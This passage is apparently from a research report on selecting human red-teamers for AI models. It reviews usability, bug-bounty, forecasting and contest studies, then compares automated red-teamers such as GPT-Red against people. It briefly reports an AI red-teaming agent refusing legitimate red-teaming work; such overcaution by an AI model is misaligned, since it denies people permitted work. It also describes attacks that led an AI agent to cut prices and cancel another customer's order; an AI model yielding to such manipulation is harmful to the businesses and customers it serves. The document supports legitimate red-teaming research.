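| Forecasting | No | No | No, but the questions are always new |

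The last column matters most for prediction, because a method that earned someone a good record may stop working once the faults it finds are fixed. Most of the studies below measured people on a target that did not change.

### Knowing the type of product

In a heuristic evaluation, people examine a design without watching anyone use it and list the ways it breaks general principles, such as preventing errors. For *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) gave three groups the same printed dialogue between a bank's telephone system and a customer to evaluate. The customer keys in all the details of a $1,000 transfer and only then learns that the function is unavailable to them. The groups were 31 computer science students with no training in interface design, 19 usability specialists, and 14 usability specialists who had also worked on telephone systems.

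The dialogue contained 16 problems. The first row of the table gives the average share of them that one person found. The other rows are averages calculated from Nielsen's figures for each problem.

| Problems | Students | Usability specialists | Specialists who also knew telephone systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| The 6 that Nielsen had missed | 11% | 35% | 62% |
| The 13 left after removing the 3 most obvious | 12% | 33% | 55% |

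The differences between the groups in the first row are large and statistically significant. The second row is more relevant to novel failures, because it covers six problems that Nielsen, an expert, added to the list only after reading the evaluators' reports. The telephone specialists found these about as often as the other ten, while the students found only 11 percent of them, compared with 28 percent of the other ten. With only six problems this is weak evidence, but it suggests that knowledge of the product matters most for faults that the owner has overlooked.

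The third row leaves out the three most obvious problems, to imitate a target that has been partly fixed. More than half of the students noticed each of these problems, so a developer would probably have fixed them first. The telephone specialists find 2.8 times as many problems as the students before the fix and 4.6 times as many after it. Some of this increase results from the calculation itself, which removes the problems that were easiest for students, but real developers also tend to hear first about the faults that everyone notices.

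About two thirds of the telephone specialists' lead over the other specialists came from five problems, all connected with using a telephone. For example, the system read out the number of each menu option before describing it, so callers had to remember a number without knowing whether they would need it. This bothered 71 percent of the telephone specialists and 11 percent of the other specialists. Nielsen concluded that the telephone specialists knew more about this kind of product and were not necessarily better evaluators in general. An employer might therefore expect someone who has tested many shop chatbots to have a smaller advantage when testing a medical one.

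The study compared existing groups, so the specialists may also have differed from the students in age or motivation. Nielsen decided what counted as a problem without data on whether the problems troubled real customers, so some of the specialists' advantage could come from sharing his idea of a problem. The task also required only reading, while a red-teamer has to make a chatbot fail before there is a fault to find.

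Nielsen also combined this study with five others, which gave 211 problems in six systems. Evaluators were more likely to find any given serious problem than any given minor one, but they found about twice as many minor problems (8.1 against 4.1 per system) because there were more of them. A count of faults therefore mostly measures how many minor ones a person finds.

### Whether good evaluators stay good

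Few studies have measured the same people on two different targets, a check that the published records of red-teaming contests lack. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) had 34 computer science students who had attended a lecture on usability principles evaluate two live telephone systems, one for a savings bank and one for Copenhagen's buses. Nielsen and Molich left out four problems that the systems shared, so nobody could score twice for the same discovery.

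The share of problems a student found in one system explained 33 percent of the variance in the share found in the other, a correlation of 0.57. That is high by the standards of hiring research, and it means a perfect test of lasting skill could correlate with results on either system at up to 0.76. All the students had similar training, which probably lowered the correlation between the two systems. Nielsen and Molich called the relationship "very weak" and suggested that people might have very little consistent ability to find problems, which seems too pessimistic.

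There are also reasons to expect less consistency in red-teaming. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.29 to 0.76. The two systems were much alike, and Nielsen and Molich expected people to be less consistent across more varied products. Students who took the course seriously may have worked harder on both evaluations, so the correlation may partly reflect effort.

Nielsen and Molich ran two other experiments, one with 37 students and one with 77 readers of a Danish computer magazine who entered a contest. The average evaluator found between 20 and 51 percent of the known problems, depending on the system. Evaluators differed more when the system was harder to evaluate. A trial task meant to separate good red-team applicants from average ones should therefore be difficult.

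Some of the weakest evaluators found problems that almost everyone else missed, and some of the strongest overlooked easy ones. If red-teaming is similar, an employer who hires the people who each find the most faults will miss a few rare ones. This is a reason to choose a team partly by the combined set of faults its members find.

### How little evaluators' findings overlap

Usability researchers use the term "evaluator effect" for differences in the problems that evaluators find when they study the same product. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators watch the same four video recordings of people using a product. The evaluators identified 93 problems in total, of which 20 percent were found by all four and 46 percent by only one. They agreed more about severe problems, but 22 percent of those were still found by only one evaluator.

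Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of three evaluation methods. They measured agreement between pairs of evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. Average agreement ranged from 5 to 65 percent. Evaluators found different problems whether they were beginners or experienced, and whether the systems were simple or complex.

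Even experienced evaluators differ in the problems they report. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recordings of user tests. Nine watched sessions with a moderator, and each reported on average 33 percent of all the problems the group reported. If no two people had reported the same problem, the average would have been 11 percent. The other ten watched sessions without a moderator and reported on average 32 percent of their group's problems.

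It would be easy to conclude that finding faults is mostly luck, but low overlap doesn't show this. Suppose two equally skilled evaluators each find a share p of the problems, and which ones they find is random. Their expected agreement is approximately:

agreement = p / (2 − p)

If two people each find 33 percent of the problems in every product they examine, they will agree on only about 20 percent of the problems that either found, even though their counts are perfectly consistent. Low overlap makes it hard to predict which faults a person will find, but an employer may still be able to predict how many. The correlation of 0.57 between the two telephone systems is more useful for that purpose.

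The professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that more than one person reported, 24 percent in the moderated sessions and 30 percent in the unmoderated ones were rated critical by one professional and minor by another. Everyone had watched the same recordings, so the disagreement must have come from their judgement. Red-teamers who rate the severity of their own findings could easily differ as much.

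### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, the owner of a website or piece of software invites outsiders to report security faults, often for money. Bug bounty work resembles red-teaming more than usability evaluation does, because the target has defences and the owner fixes the reported faults. The programmes also keep good records, but they seldom test participants.

*A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) analysed nearly 160,000 faults that people reported between 2015 and late 2017 through Open Bug Bounty, a website that pays no rewards itself. The median participant reported ten faults, and about 19 percent reported only one. The most productive person reported over 23,000, about one in seven of the total.

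No usability study shows differences nearly this large. In the experiments by Nielsen and Molich, an evaluator at the 75th percentile found roughly twice as many problems as one at the 25th. But everyone in those experiments examined the same product once, whereas people on Open Bug Bounty decided how long to search and could use programs that scan websites automatically. Ruohonen and Allodi think that these programs explain much of the gap. The reports mainly concerned one common type of fault, which a program can look for on thousands of sites. The top participant was evidently good at large-scale scanning, but that skill may be of little help in persuading a chatbot to give a refund.

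The counts roughly followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a rough bell curve. Such a distribution can arise when several factors multiply. Suppose one person works four times as many hours as another, uses a tool that is 50 times as fast, and is twice as likely to find a fault on each site. That person will report 400 times as many faults, despite being only twice as skilled at each site.

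With such unequal results, researchers can badly underestimate how well a test predicts productivity. Suppose a test with bell-curve scores ranked all the participants perfectly by productivity. If their counts followed a log-normal distribution with a median of ten and 19 percent of people at one, the correlation between test scores and counts would be only about 0.2 in a large sample, because a few enormous counts dominate the calculation and no ordinary test score is comparably extreme. Researchers can avoid this by correlating test scores with people's ranks or the logarithms of their counts. They would need to do the same for red-teaming if a few people find most of the failures.

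Ruohonen and Allodi found that fixing times did not differ noticeably between more and less productive participants, although they had expected that people who had reported thousands of faults might have learned to communicate better with website owners. The result is only slight evidence that finding failures and documenting them well are separate skills, because the owners largely determine how long a fix takes.

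Owners took over seven months on average to fix a fault, and at least 19 percent of the reported faults probably remained open at the end of the study. A participant could therefore keep using one method for a long time. Red-teamers whose developer fixes failures within weeks would have to keep changing methods, so someone who excelled in the study might do poorly in that setting.

Paid programmes show more clearly how the rate of discovery changes as a target improves. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public HackerOne programmes. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. If t is in weeks, the tenth week brings about 40 percent as many discoveries as the first, and the 52nd about 21 percent.

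This makes raw counts unfair to hunters who join late. Suppose two equally good hunters each work on the same programme for 26 weeks, but one starts at the launch and the other half a year later. If their chances follow the curve, the second will find about 56 faults for every 100 that the first finds. The real gap may be smaller, because the curve also reflects people leaving for newer programmes. Still, an employer who compares two red-teamers' records should check that they tested the same model at a similar stage.

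Maillart and colleagues also concluded that each person can expect to find only a limited number of faults in one programme. In their model, someone who has found a fault has a fixed chance of finding another. If that chance is 80 percent, the person will find five on average, including the first. They relate this to an older theory that people bring different skills and ways of thinking to a program, so each can find faults that others miss. If they are right, a red-teamer's results on one model may decline without any loss of skill, and moving to a new model would restore them.

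In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, Hata, Guo and Babar (2017) examined the histories of 82 programmes with 2,504 contributors and ran a survey. Contributors who stayed with particular projects had different motives from those who did not. An employer with a single chatbot may prefer people who stay, but could not tell from a list of someone's past findings alone why that person stayed.

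### Professional hackers and contest players

Two recent studies recorded characteristics of security attackers before they started work. In the first, Kim and colleagues studied 33 professionals who attacked a simulated company network. Besides the results for reflective thinking, they found that people with higher risk-taking scores made more use of two types of technique, one for gaining entry and one for gathering data. For each standard deviation increase in risk-taking score, people used these about three times as often relative to how often they scanned the network. Like the other specific associations in the study, these are uncertain once we allow for the extra variation in the counts.

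A comparison of participants in the expert and open divisions found no significant effect of expertise (p = 0.58). Kim and colleagues suggest that how people think may influence their choice of technique more than their training or experience does.

But they tested expertise differently from the psychological measures. For each measure, they checked whether high scorers favoured some techniques over others, but for expertise they checked only whether experts used more techniques in total. If experts scanned the network less than other people but moved between machines more, and the totals were equal, this test would show no effect. The same pattern among reflective thinkers would have counted as a clear effect. The comparison also covered a narrow range of expertise, since people in both divisions were skilled, and the researchers had to leave out 31 others whose data were incomplete.

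An employer should therefore not conclude from this study that personality matters more than experience. Like red-teamers, the professionals worked against a system with many possible routes. But they pursued objectives that the organisers had set, and the analysis doesn't cover how they adapted when a route closed.

The second study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), took place at a university capture-the-flag contest, where players attack purpose-built systems to recover a hidden piece of text. Of the 95 people at the contest, 41 agreed to take part in the study. Before the contest, they reported how many such contests they had attended, rated their knowledge of security topics and estimated how many security challenges they had solved with AI. They then had 24 hours to work on 17 new challenges, with an AI assistant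 available to everyone.

Having attended an earlier contest made no visible difference to who scored highest. First-timers made up four of the ten highest scorers (40 percent) and 17 of the 41 participants (41 percent). Another four of the top ten had attended only one or two earlier contests.

Knowledge of security did seem to matter. Seven of those eight high scorers had rated their knowledge as at least intermediate, compared with 46 percent of all participants. One player had entered only one earlier contest but had the highest self-rated knowledge on a three-person team, and earned 60 percent of the team's points. This agrees with Nielsen's finding that specialists did better with products they knew, though a self-rating is a much cruder measure.

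Players with more AI experience also did better. Those who had solved more security challenges with AI succeeded in 62 percent of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27 percent for inexperienced players. Tang and colleagues argue that experience with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge, because 64 percent of the players with little knowledge but high AI expertise reached intermediate or high scores. That percentage is hard to interpret because, going by the paper's other figures, this group had only three people. Since 64 percent of three is not a whole number, the researchers must have grouped people differently for this result.

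As in red-teaming an AI model, the target resisted and players had to phrase requests to a language model. But the organisers had written every challenge in advance, and a challenge stayed the same after someone solved it, so the scores could not reward finding novel failures. The scores may also be a poor measure of human ability. An AI agent using a 2025 model and no human help earned enough points to come second among the human teams. A player who passed whole challenges to a good AI assistant could therefore have scored well without finding any of the faults.

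### Tests and past results in forecasting

Forecasters predict events such as elections and changes in commodity prices. They don't search for faults, but researchers have studied them in a way that no one has studied red-teamers. The researchers gave forecasters tests, had them make predictions for months and scored every prediction. These scores are more objective than most judgements of a chatbot's replies, because an event either happens or doesn't.

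The best-known way to find good forecasters is slow. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the organisers of a large tournament selected "superforecasters" purely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and included over 100 questions. An employer could find good red-teamers the same way, by hiring many people and keeping the best, but that would be expensive and hard on the people let go.

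Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared how well accuracy can be predicted from past results and from tests that people can take before they start forecasting. They used two seasons of a later tournament. The first had 188 questions and 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts, and the second had 398 questions and 547 paid online workers. Participants took 106 test items on reasoning, numerical ability, thinking style and political knowledge in the first season, and a shorter set of 36 in the second.

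The researchers split each season's questions chronologically into three batches. They measured people's accuracy on the first batch, used the second to work out how much weight to give each predictor, and checked the resulting forecasts of people's accuracy against the third. The table shows the correlations with accuracy on the third batch.

| Predictors used | Season 1 (202 people) | Season 2 (391 people) |
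|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Past performance predicted later accuracy significantly better than the tests did in both seasons. If scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on the tests had about a 57 percent chance of being in the top half for later accuracy. For a person in the top half for past performance, the chance was about 63 percent in the first season and 69 percent in the second. Adding the tests to past performance did not improve the predictions at all.

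Past performance outweighed the tests after only 20 questions had been settled, when participants in the second season had made about nine forecasts each. An employer might therefore learn more from a trial task of moderate length than from an hour of psychological tests. But the researchers could calculate how difficult each question was because many people had answered it. An employer with a handful of applicants could not adjust a trial task's results in the same way.

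Persistence also predicted accuracy. In the first season, until about 40 questions had been settled, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Many of those forecasts were revisions of earlier ones, so this may show that going back to a problem helps. In the second season, paid workers all made a similar number of forecasts, and past accuracy was the best predictor from the start. The same might be true of red-teamers who are paid by the hour.

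Education was the most important of the tests and background measures in the first season, accounting for 44 percent of what they explained together, but it had no predictive value in the second. The researchers think this is probably because only 11 percent of the paid workers had a degree, so people differed too little in education for it to show an effect. This is a reason for caution about job requirements, since a background that seems to predict success in one pool of applicants may not predict it in another.

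Range restriction may also have made the tests less predictive in older research. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed over 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. It too found links between accuracy and ability, thinking style and knowledge, but the participants were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

Better tests can narrow the gap. Himmelstein and other researchers later developed a one-hour test, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024) reports that it explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. Its tasks on specific skills, such as taking account of how common an event usually is, predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

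However, the test also contains real forecasting questions. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, explains that people answer these by giving five increasing values for a future quantity, which together show how likely they consider each range of outcomes. The test is therefore partly a work sample, and its success doesn't show that trait tests alone can predict forecasting skill. The 75 percent figure also looks high, given how noisy accuracy scores can be. In the second season of the earlier tournament, accuracy in one half of the season correlated at 0.66 with accuracy in the other half. The 75 percent figure must come from a more reliable measure of accuracy or from a calculation that removes noise.

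The test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, according to the newsletter *Telling the Future*. Two thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter would have missed the other third. A similar test for red-teamers might work best as a first filter, followed by a longer trial.

Past performance could be less useful for predicting success in red-teaming than in forecasting. Forecasters face new questions all the time, but a good method keeps working because events don't change in response to it. Developers, however, fix the failures that red-teamers find, so someone who has relied on one technique may find little once the developer has blocked it. Finding failures in several successive versions of a model shows that a person can adapt. An employer reading a list of past findings should therefore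 look at how many times the person found new failures after developers had fixed earlier ones.

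## Experiments with AI systems as red-teamers

Researchers can give an AI model a creativity test and then have it red-team thousands of times, which would be slow and expensive with people. More capable models are better red-teamers, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had far outperformed human contestants. These experiments provide little evidence about which people would score well on a red-teaming trial, but their results affect which red-teaming work an employer needs people to do.

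### General capability and attack success

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack one another in ways that imitated human red-teamers. The first version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers used these results to derive a formula that predicts success against a given target from the capability gap between attacker and target. The revised version, with the new title, was published at a 2026 conference.

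Success also correlated with high scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Panfilov and colleagues want developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Models that do well on psychology questions usually do well on physics questions too, so it is hard to tell which kind of knowledge matters, or whether the result is a reason for employers to hire psychologists. A model that can answer exam questions about persuasion also may not be good at persuading people.

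The researchers suggest that human red-teamers may become ineffective as models improve, because people's capability stays roughly fixed. That could happen, but exam scores are a poor way to compare people with models. Most contestants who have broken a recent model would probably score lower than that model on a broad academic exam. People can also use AI tools, so their capability is not really fixed.

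### Creativity tests given to models

Schapiro and colleagues tested whether creativity tests designed for people predict how creative AI models are. They gave 55 models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for unrelated words, and three other tests:

- The Remote Associates Test asks for one word that links three others. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese".
- PACE asks for chains of words in which each word is associated with the one before. A chain scores well if it travels far in meaning.
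- The Conditional Divergent Association Task asks for words that are unlike one another but all related to a cue word.

The researchers compared the scores with seven benchmarks of creative work, none of which involved red-teaming. In each cell below, the first number is the correlation with the benchmark, and the second is the correlation after controlling for general capability, measured by MMLU-Pro. The creative writing column is an average over three benchmarks, and the varied answers column is an average over two.

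| Test | Creative writing | Varied answers | Combining ideas | Scientific ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.18, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.32 | 0.23, 0.20 |
| PACE | 0.73, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.12 | 0.70, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.28 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.52, 0.17 | -0.13, -0.07 | 0.58, 0.14 | 0.23, 0.07 |
| Conditional version | 0.11, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.28 | -0.06, -0.26 | 0.05, -0.04 |

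The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing. It was the only test that still had a statistically significant correlation with all three writing benchmarks after the adjustment. PACE had the highest unadjusted correlations with writing, but general capability explained a larger share of them.

The Remote Associates Test mostly measured general capability. The adjustment works as follows, where v is the correlation between test and benchmark, a is the correlation between test and capability, and R is the correlation between capability and benchmark:

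remaining correlation = (v − a × R) / √(1 − R²)

For one writing benchmark, which ranks models by users' preferences, v was 0.62 and R was 0.87. The published figures imply that a was about 0.63, so the result is (0.62 − 0.63 × 0.87) / √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.15. An employer could use the same calculation to see whether adding a creativity test to a reasoning test improves predictions of red-teaming skill.

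General capability explained about 76 percent of the differences between models on that benchmark (0.87 squared), but only 22 percent on another writing benchmark and 3 percent for scientific ideas. No test correlated significantly with scientific ideas after the adjustment, but only about 22 models had all the necessary scores, so the study could not reliably detect a correlation much below 0.56.

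The results on answer variety are the most relevant to finding novel failures. No test predicted whether a model would give different answers when asked the same open question repeatedly, and more capable models gave less varied answers on both benchmarks. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after training to follow instructions. Average scores on the Divergent Association Task rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words each model used over 40 attempts fell from 296 to 97. A red-teamer with one very original idea might similarly do well on a short test and then keep returning to that idea for months.

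### Why correlations across models may not hold across people

Models differ from one another far more than job applicants usually do. On the Remote Associates Test, one small model solved none of the 30 puzzles, while several others solved 29. Suppose capability correlates with red-teaming success at 0.80 across models. If applicants vary only a quarter as much in capability, the correlation among them would be 0.32, even if capability helped people as much as it helps models.

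Newer models also tend to have had more data and computing power, which improve most abilities together. Two abilities can therefore be correlated across models even if neither causes the other. This doesn't apply to people, among whom intelligence and divergent thinking are only weakly correlated. Models from the same company also share data and training methods, so 55 models from ten companies provide less independent evidence than 55 unrelated people would.

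The same test can also measure different things in models and in people. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of repeating digits from memory, which is common in human intelligence tests but would reveal little about a computer. A model might do well on the Divergent Association Task because it has memorised a list of unrelated words, follows a simple procedure for choosing them, or is good at making distant associations. Only the last should help with other creative work.

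### Expert and ordinary-user personas

Researchers can also ask one model to write as different kinds of people, which keeps its general capability constant. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older model, rewrite test prompts from the viewpoint of either a "red-teaming expert" or an ordinary user. They wrote two personas of each type and had the model generate others to suit each prompt. Each condition had 200 rounds of ten prompts. The last column below shows how little the prompts overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1.

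| Persona | Successful prompts | Rounds with at least one success | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Expert: political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 |
| User: yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 |
| Generated users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 |

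Expert personas succeeded more often, and user personas generally produced more varied prompts. But generated expert and user personas succeeded at least once in almost the same share of rounds. The experts' extra successes were mostly in rounds where they had already succeeded, which is less useful to a developer than succeeding in new ones.

The pattern resembles the one in Yu and colleagues' experiment, in which experts tended to succeed more and novices tried more varied attacks. The two results should not be treated as confirming each other, because Deng and colleagues did not design the personas to show what real people with those backgrounds would do, and they warn that the personas can be stereotypical. The two handwritten expert personas also differed by ten percentage points, so the choice of persona mattered about as much as its type. GPT-4o was both the target and the judge, so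 some of the differences may be specific to that model.

### GPT-Red and human contestants

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained a model specifically for red-teaming by having it practise against many other models that were learning to resist it at the same time. To compare GPT-Red with people, they recreated the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed, in which entrants tried to mislead AI agents. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios were different from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

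The gap is large, but 13 percent probably understates what the best people can do. Wallace and colleagues describe it as an average attack success rate, so it seems to reflect typical human attacks. In the original contest, one entrant's attacks worked in about half of the scenarios, although that count covers several models. Many entrants may also have spent little time on GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-Red had practised against a range of earlier OpenAI models and could test its attacks on the target before submitting one.

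The comparison also included GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model. When it wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI made GPT-Red by training GPT-5.5 further, so the difference came from practice at red-teaming rather than a more capable starting model. On a separate set of ten tasks, the two made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept improving. If the same is true of people, an employer might gain more from training recruits well than from selecting them slightly better.

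In early GPT-Red experiments, models that trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attack, and adding more targets made their attacks more varied. A trial task that uses only one chatbot might likewise favour people who find one trick that works on it.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at every kind of red-teaming. People may, for example, find new scenarios or classes of attack that the model missed. The contest could not test this, because the organisers had chosen the scenarios and the goals. People also chose the three objectives in another test, in which GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

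AI can also find new kinds of attack. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that earlier automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. But an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new at the time, with a success rate that reached at least 95 percent against GPT-5.1. Other researchers independently discovered the same class at about the same time. People may have an advantage at finding novel failures, but nobody has measured how large it is.

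Dheekonda, a developer of another AI red-teaming agent, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends heavily on context, and testing new types of system. This is informed opinion, since nobody had formally compared that agent with human experts. The agent also sometimes refused legitimate red-teaming work because its underlying model classified the task as harmful, so an AI red-teamer's low success can reflect refusals as well as lack of skill.

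### Which human skills are worth selecting for

An employer with a good automated red-teamer should care more about how many failures a person finds that the software would have missed than about how many the person finds in total. In this invented example, two people and an AI system test the same chatbot.

| | Failures the person finds | Failures the AI also finds | Failures only the person finds |
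|---|---|---|---|
| First red-teamer | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Second red-teamer | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The first person is more than three times as productive as the second without the AI system, but the second adds more when they both use it. A test that predicts the total number of failures a person finds could therefore favour the wrong applicant.

Among human red-teaming skills, persistence with a known scenario probably loses the most value, because software can make thousands of attempts with little effort. For example, an AI system can keep trying to get a shop's chatbot to refund a year-old coat, but someone still has to think of checking whether the bot would tell a customer's partner about a surprise gift. That takes imagination and some knowledge of how people use the shop. Subject knowledge should also remain valuable for recognising harmful answers that an automated judge accepts as safe.

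This makes divergent thinking tests more relevant but no more accurate. Failures that only people find may also be too rare for any test to predict well. AI models can suggest scenarios too, although Haase and colleagues found that few of the models' ideas were as creative as those of the most creative people. An employer might therefore need unusually inventive people, and a weak test will miss many of them.

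People's advantages over AI red-teamers may also change quickly. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and getting models to produce forbidden content, and they plan to extend its training in all three. When they reran the human attacks from the contest on the later model GPT-5.6, none of them worked. OpenAI intends to keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red, but an employer that selects people for the one thing its current software does badly may need different people after the next update. Selecting people who quickly learn new kinds of systems could be safer. A trial task could measure this ability by giving applicants an unfamiliar product and comparing their performance in the first and third hours.

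## How a direct validation study could be run

To learn whether tests predict red-teaming skill, researchers would have to test several hundred people, give them all the same paid red-teaming work whatever their scores, and compare each person's scores with what that person finds. Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers in their experiment, but state that such simulations can't replace research with people. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) gives general guidance on studies of hiring methods. Researchers studying red-teamers also have to deal with targets that change and findings that are hard to score.

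| Stage | What participants do | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Describe their background | 15 minutes |
| Tests | Take divergent thinking, writing and reasoning tests | 75 minutes |
| Work sample | Red-team two chatbots and report the failures | 90 minutes |
| Follow-up | Red-team four other products for pay | 60 hours over six weeks |

### Recruiting and testing participants

The researchers would advertise openly and accept any adult who writes the chatbots' language well enough to use them. If too many people apply, they should choose by lottery, because picking the most promising applicants narrows the range of scores. If a test correlates with performance at 0.33, about 70 people are enough to detect the correlation. Admitting only the top half on that test would lower the correlation to about 0.21 and raise the number of people needed to about 182. Admitting the top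 half on an interview that correlates at 0.30 with both the test and performance would raise the number only to about 92. *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction* likewise finds that selection on a different measure usually requires much smaller samples than selection on the test itself.

Before the tests, participants would report their occupation, education, security experience, earlier red-teaming and knowledge of published attacks. They would then take the three tests under supervision and in random order. In the divergent thinking test, everyone could give the same number of answers, half about everyday objects and half about ways a shop's chatbot might harm a customer. Comparing the two halves would show whether questions closer to the job predict red-teaming skill better. For the writing test, participants could have 30 minutes to write an explanation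 of a technical problem for a non-expert.

Real applicants have a strong reason to do well, and Sackett and colleagues list differences in motivation among the possible reasons hiring studies disagree. Paying participants a bonus for high scores would make them behave more like applicants. If an AI model marks the essays, the study should meet the minimum criteria in SIOP (2024), which include consistent scores on reassessment and a record of every scoring decision. The researchers could check consistency by having some participants write a second essay two weeks later.

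An employer may be unwilling to hire people without regard to their test scores. Sackett and colleagues suggest a cheaper design. The employer tests its current staff, and also tests applicants to find out how much their scores vary, but doesn't use those scores in hiring. This allows a proper correction for range restriction, but it can't show how people with no red-teaming experience would have done at the job.

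### Building the work sample

Participants could spend 10 minutes reading the rules and practising, 60 minutes probing two chatbots, and 20 minutes writing up what they found. The first chatbot could be the shop's, and participants would try to achieve set goals, such as getting a refund on a year-old coat. The second could handle bookings for a gym, and participants would look for anything that might harm a customer. The set goals would measure how often a person succeeds, while the open search would give some evidence of whether the person can decide what to look for.

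The scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues are a useful template. Each specifies an ordinary task for the AI agent, where an attacker can add text, the harmful action to aim for and the criteria for success. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model also graded its final reply from 0 to 10. Replies had to score above 7. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. For the shop's chatbot, software could check whether a refund had entered the order system, so there would be little dispute about whether an attack had succeeded. People would have to judge the results of the open search.

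The contest also suggests a way to score people without penalising exploration. Entrants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 13 percent of submissions succeeded, compared with 3 percent of all attempts. An employer could allow unlimited attempts but only ten submissions, which would reward people for recognising their best results.

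The researchers should run a pilot with about 30 people and replace any goals that nearly everyone or nobody reaches. All participants should get the same written instructions, and any answer to one person's question should go to everyone. Feffer and colleagues point out that organisers of in-person exercises may have clarified the task in conversations missing from the published reports.

### Measuring several weeks of work

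After the tests, each participant would spend 15 hours red-teaming each of the same four products, which run on different models. The order would be random, so that no group gains an advantage from practice or an easy target. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, one model was added partway through and another was unavailable for a time. These gaps would matter more in a study of people. Using frozen copies of the models would prevent such gaps, as well as unannounced updates.

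The researchers should nevertheless repair two of the products halfway through the study by blocking the failures found so far, and give all participants the repaired versions at the same time. Comparing each participant's results before and after the repair would show who can adapt and who relied on one technique.

A single successful attack may be a fluke. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The study could rerun each reported attack five times and accept it if it works at least twice. An attack that works half the time would pass this check 81 percent of the time, and one that works 5 percent of the time would pass only 2 percent of the time.

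Two judges would then rate the severity of each confirmed failure without knowing who found it or how that person scored on the tests. They would read the original conversation instead of the participant's report, because good prose could make a failure seem more serious, and the writing test would then seem to predict red-teaming skill better than it does. Someone else would score the report by trying to reproduce the failure from it.

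To judge novelty, an expert would compare each failure with a list of known failures that the developer completed before the study began. If five participants independently find a failure that isn't on the list, all five should get credit, because crediting only the first would mostly reward speed.

### Fixing the analysis beforehand

Five predictors (background, the three tests and the work sample) and four kinds of skill give 20 correlations. If all the true correlations were zero and the 20 significance tests were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. The researchers should therefore publish their plan before collecting data and name one main outcome, such as the number of distinct confirmed failures weighted by severity. They should also state how they will handle people who leave early and a few very large counts.

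The plan should specify the order in which predictors enter the forecast, because an employer who already uses a work sample and a reasoning test needs to know how much the creativity and writing tests add. A forecast that combines several tests will look more accurate in the group used to build it than in a new group. Five tests unrelated to red-teaming skill would appear to explain about 5 percent of the variance among 100 people, equivalent to a correlation of 0.22. The researchers should set the tests' weights using one part of the sample and check the forecasts on the rest.

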